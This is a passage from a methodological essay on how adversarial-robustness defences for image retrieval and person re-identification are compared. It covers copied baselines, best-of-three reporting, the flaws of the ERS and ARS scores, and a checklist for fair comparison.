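APNet's white-box results on these two datasets include only the copied baseline. Under FNA on Market-1501, the full defence scores 27.7 mAP points higher than that baseline, but readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from the defence.

Copied scores can stay in use for years. The ACT result on CUB with 32 attack steps (27.5% clean R@1) first appeared in a 2021 paper by Zhou, Wang and colleagues. Zhou and Patel printed the same scores in 2022, as did Tian and colleagues in 2024. For ResNet-18, the 2021 paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001 and the 2022 paper gives 0.001, although Zhou and Patel say they follow the earlier set-up. Unless one of these rates is a misprint, the baseline and the new method were trained with learning rates that differ by a factor of 100.

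An error in a copied row can also spread to new calculations. Tian and colleagues report a score of 23.9% for the undefended encoder on CUB, which is its robust R@1 of 14.1% divided by a clean R@1 of 58.9% that is probably a misprint. With the 53.9% given in the earlier papers, the score would be 26.2%.

### Batch size and the best of three runs

Retraining the baseline removes the largest distortion, but the comparison still depends on the baseline's settings. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues trained both the plain baseline and their full defence with four batch sizes. Each cell gives mAP and Rank-1 in per cent under FNA on Market-1501.

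| Batch size | Plain baseline | Full defence |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30.72 / 55.88 | 33.43 / 57.87 |
| 64 (default) | 28.38 / 52.26 | 31.99 / 55.17 |
| 128 | 25.49 / 48.43 | 27.76 / 49.38 |
| 256 | 23.12 / 44.60 | 26.59 / 48.75 |

Under FNA, the plain baseline at batch size 32 has a higher Rank-1 than the full defence at its default batch size of 64. The same is true under Metric-IFGSM (62.35% against 62.02%), but not under SMA. A developer with a working baseline could therefore reach about the same Rank-1 under FNA by using a smaller batch as by switching to the full defence at its default settings.

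At equal batch sizes, however, the full defence always scores higher than the baseline, by 2.3 to 3.6 points of mAP. So it does seem to help, but by far less than the 23 points in the main comparison.

Differences of this size also depend on luck. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result. If scores from repeated runs are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the best of three is on average 0.85σ above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54σ above it. This advantage cancels out on average when both methods get three runs and vary equally, but not when the new method is compared with a copied score from a single run or varies more than the baseline.

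Reporting the best of three runs also makes the comparison noisier than averaging them would. The difference between two best-of-three scores has a standard deviation of about 1.06σ, compared with 0.82σ for the difference between two three-run means.

The full defence makes four additions to the baseline. In the ablation on Duke, each addition on its own lowered mAP under SMA from 40.40% to between 38.65% and 40.18%, but all four together raised it to 40.74%. The additions may work only in combination. But single additions lowered mAP by up to 1.75 points, so without knowing the spread between runs, a gain of 0.34 points is not evidence of an improvement.

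### One defence with very different scores

The offline adversarial training from Bai and colleagues has a robust Rank-1 of 46.8% in one paper and 2.35% in another. Both scores are for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 under Metric-IFGSM, but the tests differ in several ways.

| | Gong and colleagues | Zhou, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 with the defence | 46.8% | 2.35% |
| Rank-1 without a defence | 13.2% | 1.95% |
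| Budget and steps | 5/255, 15 steps | 8/255, 16 steps |
| Re-ranking | yes | apparently not |
| Trained models | a separate one for each attack | one row for all attacks |

The undefended model's scores show that the second test is harder. Re-ranking accounts for a little of the difference, since it raises the undefended model's Rank-1 in the first test from 8.1% to 13.2%. Training a separate model for each attack also favours the defence, because each model is tested only on the attack it was trained on, while a real system has to use one model against every attack.

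The budget probably isn't the main reason, since Bouniot and colleagues' direct attack at 5/255 also left such a model with almost no robustness. More likely, Gong and colleagues computed the attacks on different weights from those they tested. Citing either score as "the robustness of Bai's defence" without these details would mislead readers.

The scores are also easy to misread because the two papers print them in opposite order. Gong and colleagues put Rank-1 before mAP, while Zhou, Zhao and colleagues put mAP first, so "31.99/55.17" in their paper means an mAP of 31.99% and a Rank-1 of 55.17%. Readers can't rely on the higher number being Rank-1, because with re-ranking, the undefended model in Gong and colleagues' paper has a Rank-1 of 17.6% and an mAP of 20.0% under SMA.

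A single paper can also report two different scores for the same method. Under Metric-IFGSM, the joint defence of Gong and colleagues has a Rank-1 accuracy of 61.3% in their ablation but 66.9% in their comparison with adversarial training.

The choice between the two scores changes the conclusion. Adversarial training with scaling reaches 60.6% in the same test, so the joint defence leads it by 6.3 points with the higher score but only 0.7 with the lower one. Under LTA, the joint defence paper's own attack, the lead is 10.8 points with the higher score and 3.5 with the lower. The lead is large with both scores only under SMA, at 21.6 and 20.7 points.

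### How a collapsed encoder earns a good score

Zhou, Wang and colleagues introduced the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS) so that researchers would test a defence against many kinds of attack.

Besides the four candidate and query attacks, ERS includes targeted mismatch, which makes a query resemble an unrelated image, and the embedding shift, which counts twice, once for the distance and once for the remaining R@1. Learning to misrank pulls the query towards images of other classes and pushes it away from those of its own class. The last two attacks are greedy. One moves the query towards the nearest image of another class, and the other is meant to push the original first result out of the top four.

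The next table shows how the ERS is calculated for two of Zhou and Patel's encoders on CUB. The collapsed encoder was trained with a destination hardness of zero and has a clean R@1 of 0.8%, while the working encoder was trained with destinations from semihard triplets and has a clean R@1 of 38.4%. The conversion rules in the second column reproduce the published totals for both.

| Measurement after the attack | Points | Collapsed | Working |
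|---|---|---|---|
| CA+, position in the list (%) | position × 2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |
| CA−, position in the list (%) | 100 − position | 7.6 | 49.5 |
| QA+, position in the list (%) | position × 2 | 84.0 | 21.6 |
| QA−, position in the list (%) | 100 − position | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| Targeted mismatch, cosine similarity | 100 × (1 − similarity) | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Embedding shift, distance | 100 × (1 − distance/2) | 100.0 | 63.9 |
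| Embedding shift, R@1 (%) | unchanged | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| Learning to misrank, R@1 (%) | unchanged | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Nearest other class, R@1 (%) | unchanged | 1.0 | 25.8 |
| First result still in the top four (%) | unchanged | 14.1 | 1.2 |
| ERS (mean) | | 29.7 | 29.6 |

The collapsed encoder gets the maximum score for embedding shift because its embeddings can't move. It also scores well on CA+ and QA+, where the chosen items start near the middle of the list. These three measurements contribute three quarters of its points. The working encoder scores much higher on the three measurements of R@1, which show whether the user still gets a correct first result, but those make up only three tenths of the score.

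#### The replacement score

Tian and colleagues criticise ERS on two grounds. They argue that targeted mismatch uses cosine similarity, which doesn't suit encoders trained with Euclidean distance. They also argue that ERS ignores the state before the attack, such as whether an item started at position 49 or 51, or whether a model's clean R@1 was 30% or 60%.

Their first objection is weak, because cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same order when all embeddings have length one. The second objection better explains the odd results of targeted mismatch. After this attack, two images have a cosine similarity of 0.97 under CA-TRIDE on CUB. But CA-TRIDE's embeddings are so compact that images of different species already have a similarity of about 0.96 without an attack. Its ERS score for this attack is therefore only 3 out of 100, even though the attack may have changed very little.

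Their Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS) leaves out targeted mismatch and the shift distance. For each of the eight remaining measurements, it calculates how much of the attacker's intended change the model prevented:

$$\mathrm{ARS}=\left(1-\frac{O_r-O_i}{O_g-O_i}\right)\times100\%.$$

O_i is the value before the attack, O_r the value after it and O_g the attacker's goal. If the goal of CA+ is to move an item from position 50 to position 0 but the attack only moves it to 15, the score is 1 − (−35)/(−50), or 30%. For attacks on R@1, the goal is zero, so the formula reduces to robust R@1 divided by clean R@1. The overall score is the mean of the eight scores.

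Developers who implement ARS should use this general formula, which fits the published scores. The paper's appendix gives the goal for R@1 attacks as the clean R@1, which would make the denominator zero. It also uses the starting position as the denominator for CA− and QA−, where the goal is the bottom of the list.

ARS makes the problem with collapsed encoders worse. The collapsed encoder's R@1 is 0.8% before the attacks and 1.2%, 1.2% and 1.0% after them, which gives scores of 150%, 150% and 125%. If the starting positions are 50 for CA+ and QA+ and 0 for CA− and QA−, its overall ARS would be about 77%, compared with 35% for the working encoder. Even if each score were capped at 100%, the collapsed encoder would get 62%, which is higher than the 51.6% for CA-TRIDE, the best method on CUB in Tian and colleagues' comparison.

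Dividing by clean R@1 causes a milder version of this problem in working models. An encoder that falls from 60% to 30% under attack scores 50%, as does one that falls from 20% to 10%, although the first answers three times as many attacked queries correctly.

Changing the score also changes the size of CA-TRIDE's lead over Hardness Manipulation. In ERS, the lead is 2.6 points on CUB, 1.6 on Cars and 0.8 on SOP. In ARS, it is 4.4, 4.3 and 3.6. The methods rank in the same order under both scores, so CA-TRIDE is ahead even without the new one. But a lead in ARS points can't be compared with one in ERS points.

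Clean R@1 and robust R@1 under a few named attacks are better main results for a comparison than either average, because they are easier to interpret and make a collapse obvious.

### Comparing at equal clean accuracy

Two defences can also differ because one is trained against stronger attacks and loses more clean accuracy. The table gives clean R@1 (in per cent) and ERS on CUB for ACT and for the gradual version of Hardness Manipulation (HM) without the intra-class term, both using softhard triplets.

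| PGD steps in training | ACT | HM, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.0 / 5.1 | 47.5 / 11.7 |
| 4 | 49.3 / 7.1 | 42.7 / 20.8 |
| 8 | 42.8 / 18.7 | 38.0 / 32.4 |
| 16 | 40.5 / 23.7 | 37.0 / 34.5 |
| 32 | 39.4 / 24.2 | 36.5 / 35.9 |

At eight steps, HM's ERS is 13.7 points higher than ACT's, but its clean R@1 is 4.8 points lower. ACT with eight steps and HM with four have almost the same clean R@1, and HM's ERS is then only 2.1 points higher. ACT's lowest clean R@1 is 39.4%. Linear interpolation between HM's four-step and eight-step results gives an ERS of about 29 at that clean R@1, which is about five points higher than ACT's.

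The comparison at eight steps mixes together two advantages of HM. HM needs fewer attack steps to reach a given balance of clean accuracy and robustness, and it can reach an ERS above 30, which ACT doesn't with this sampler. A developer who needs a clean R@1 of at least 42% would benefit mainly from HM's shorter training.

Tian and colleagues matched CA-TRIDE's clean R@1 to HM's. This is much better than comparing two arbitrary settings, but it covers only one point on each method's curve.

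### A checklist for a fair comparison

The following list is for anyone running or reviewing a comparison with adversarial training. If there isn't enough computation for all of it, retraining the baseline and attacking each model properly should come first, because mistakes in either can change a result by tens of points.

1. Retrain the baseline and tune it as much as the new defence. Researchers usually try many settings for their own method, and every trial is another chance of a high score. Both methods should get the same number of trials over learning rate, batch size, triplet sampler, attack steps and training budget, with validation data deciding the winner. The published baseline score is still useful as a check: if the retrained baseline does worse, the new implementation may have a fault.

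2. Use the same training data. The full defence of Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also trains on images from a diffusion model. Adding only those images to the plain baseline raises mAP under FNA from 28.38% to 29.85% on Market-1501, which is about two fifths of the full defence's gain. A baseline with the same images would separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. If the additional images also mean more weight updates per epoch, the baseline should get the same number of updates.

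3. Start from the same network and the same pretrained weights. Otherwise, a better encoder can look like a better defence. With a ResNet-101 instead of a ResNet-50, the plain baseline of Zhou, Zhao and colleagues rises to 30.25% under FNA on Market-1501. Their full defence reaches 32.11% with the larger network, so its lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.9. This is also a good reason to test more than one network.

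4. Allow the same training computation, measured in hours on the same hardware. An epoch of the full defence takes 1.66 times as long as one of adversarial training, so in the time of its 120 epochs the baseline could train for 199. More epochs might only cause overfitting, so the baseline should be free to use the time differently, for instance on smaller batches or more trial runs. Counting attack steps isn't enough. Tian and colleagues use half as many steps as HM, but training takes only 15% less time (470 minutes against 550). If these totals cover 100 epochs of CA-TRIDE and 150 of HM, as the published settings suggest, each epoch of CA-TRIDE actually takes longer.

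5. Give the baseline the same input transformation and the same re-ranking. Under Metric-IFGSM, the joint defence of Gong and colleagues leads adversarial training by 20.1 points of Rank-1, using the higher of its two scores. When adversarial training also gets the scaling, the lead falls to 6.3 points. They deserve credit for including this row, because without it readers would attribute the whole lead to the colour changes in training. The new defence should also appear without the transformation, and both methods without re-ranking.

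6. Attack each model directly, with gradients through every part of its defence. Perturbations computed on another model are a much easier test. When Zhou, Zhao and colleagues attacked their plain baseline on Market-1501 with FNA perturbations from six undefended encoders, its mAP stayed between 60.5% and 65.3%. A direct attack with the same budget reduced it to 28.4%. Transferred attacks also make it hard to distinguish between defences, since the full defence led by about two points under them and by 1.3 on clean images. Each attack needs enough steps for its results to level off on each model.

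7. Test several budgets, and state the training budget as well. The better defence at one budget can be the worse one at another, as ARAFT and plain adversarial training showed at 2/255 and 4/255. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues train with 5/255 and test at 8/255 and 10/255, so a baseline trained with 8/255 might do better in their test, although it would probably lose clean accuracy. One of the budgets should be large enough to bring R@1 close to zero, because accuracy that survives such an attack suggests that the attack is faulty.

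8. Plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy for several training strengths of each method. Changing the number of attack steps or the training budget gives enough points for a curve. If one curve is higher everywhere, that method is better whatever the user's priorities. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much clean accuracy the user can give up. A limit set in advance, like ARAFT's five points, then picks out one point on each curve.

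9. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the mean and the spread. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of one point. With three runs of each method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the means is about ±2.3 points, and with ten runs it is about ±0.9. Three runs are enough to confirm a lead of 20 points but not one of two.

10. Check how many queries decide the result. Market-1501 has 3,368 queries, so the 0.7 points of Rank-1 between the plain baseline at batch size 32 and the full defence at 64 amount to 24 queries. Because both models answer the same queries, the useful number is how many queries only one of them gets right. If there were 300 of these, split 162 to 138, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. This test covers only the choice of queries, so it doesn't replace repeated training.

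11. Report clean R@1, clean mAP and the result of every attack separately, with any average as an addition. This makes a collapse visible and lets readers pick the attack that matches their own system. Every table should also name the order of the scores, the budget, the number of steps, any re-ranking and the model on which the attacker computed the perturbations. With these details, another researcher can tell whether a published number is comparable before copying it.
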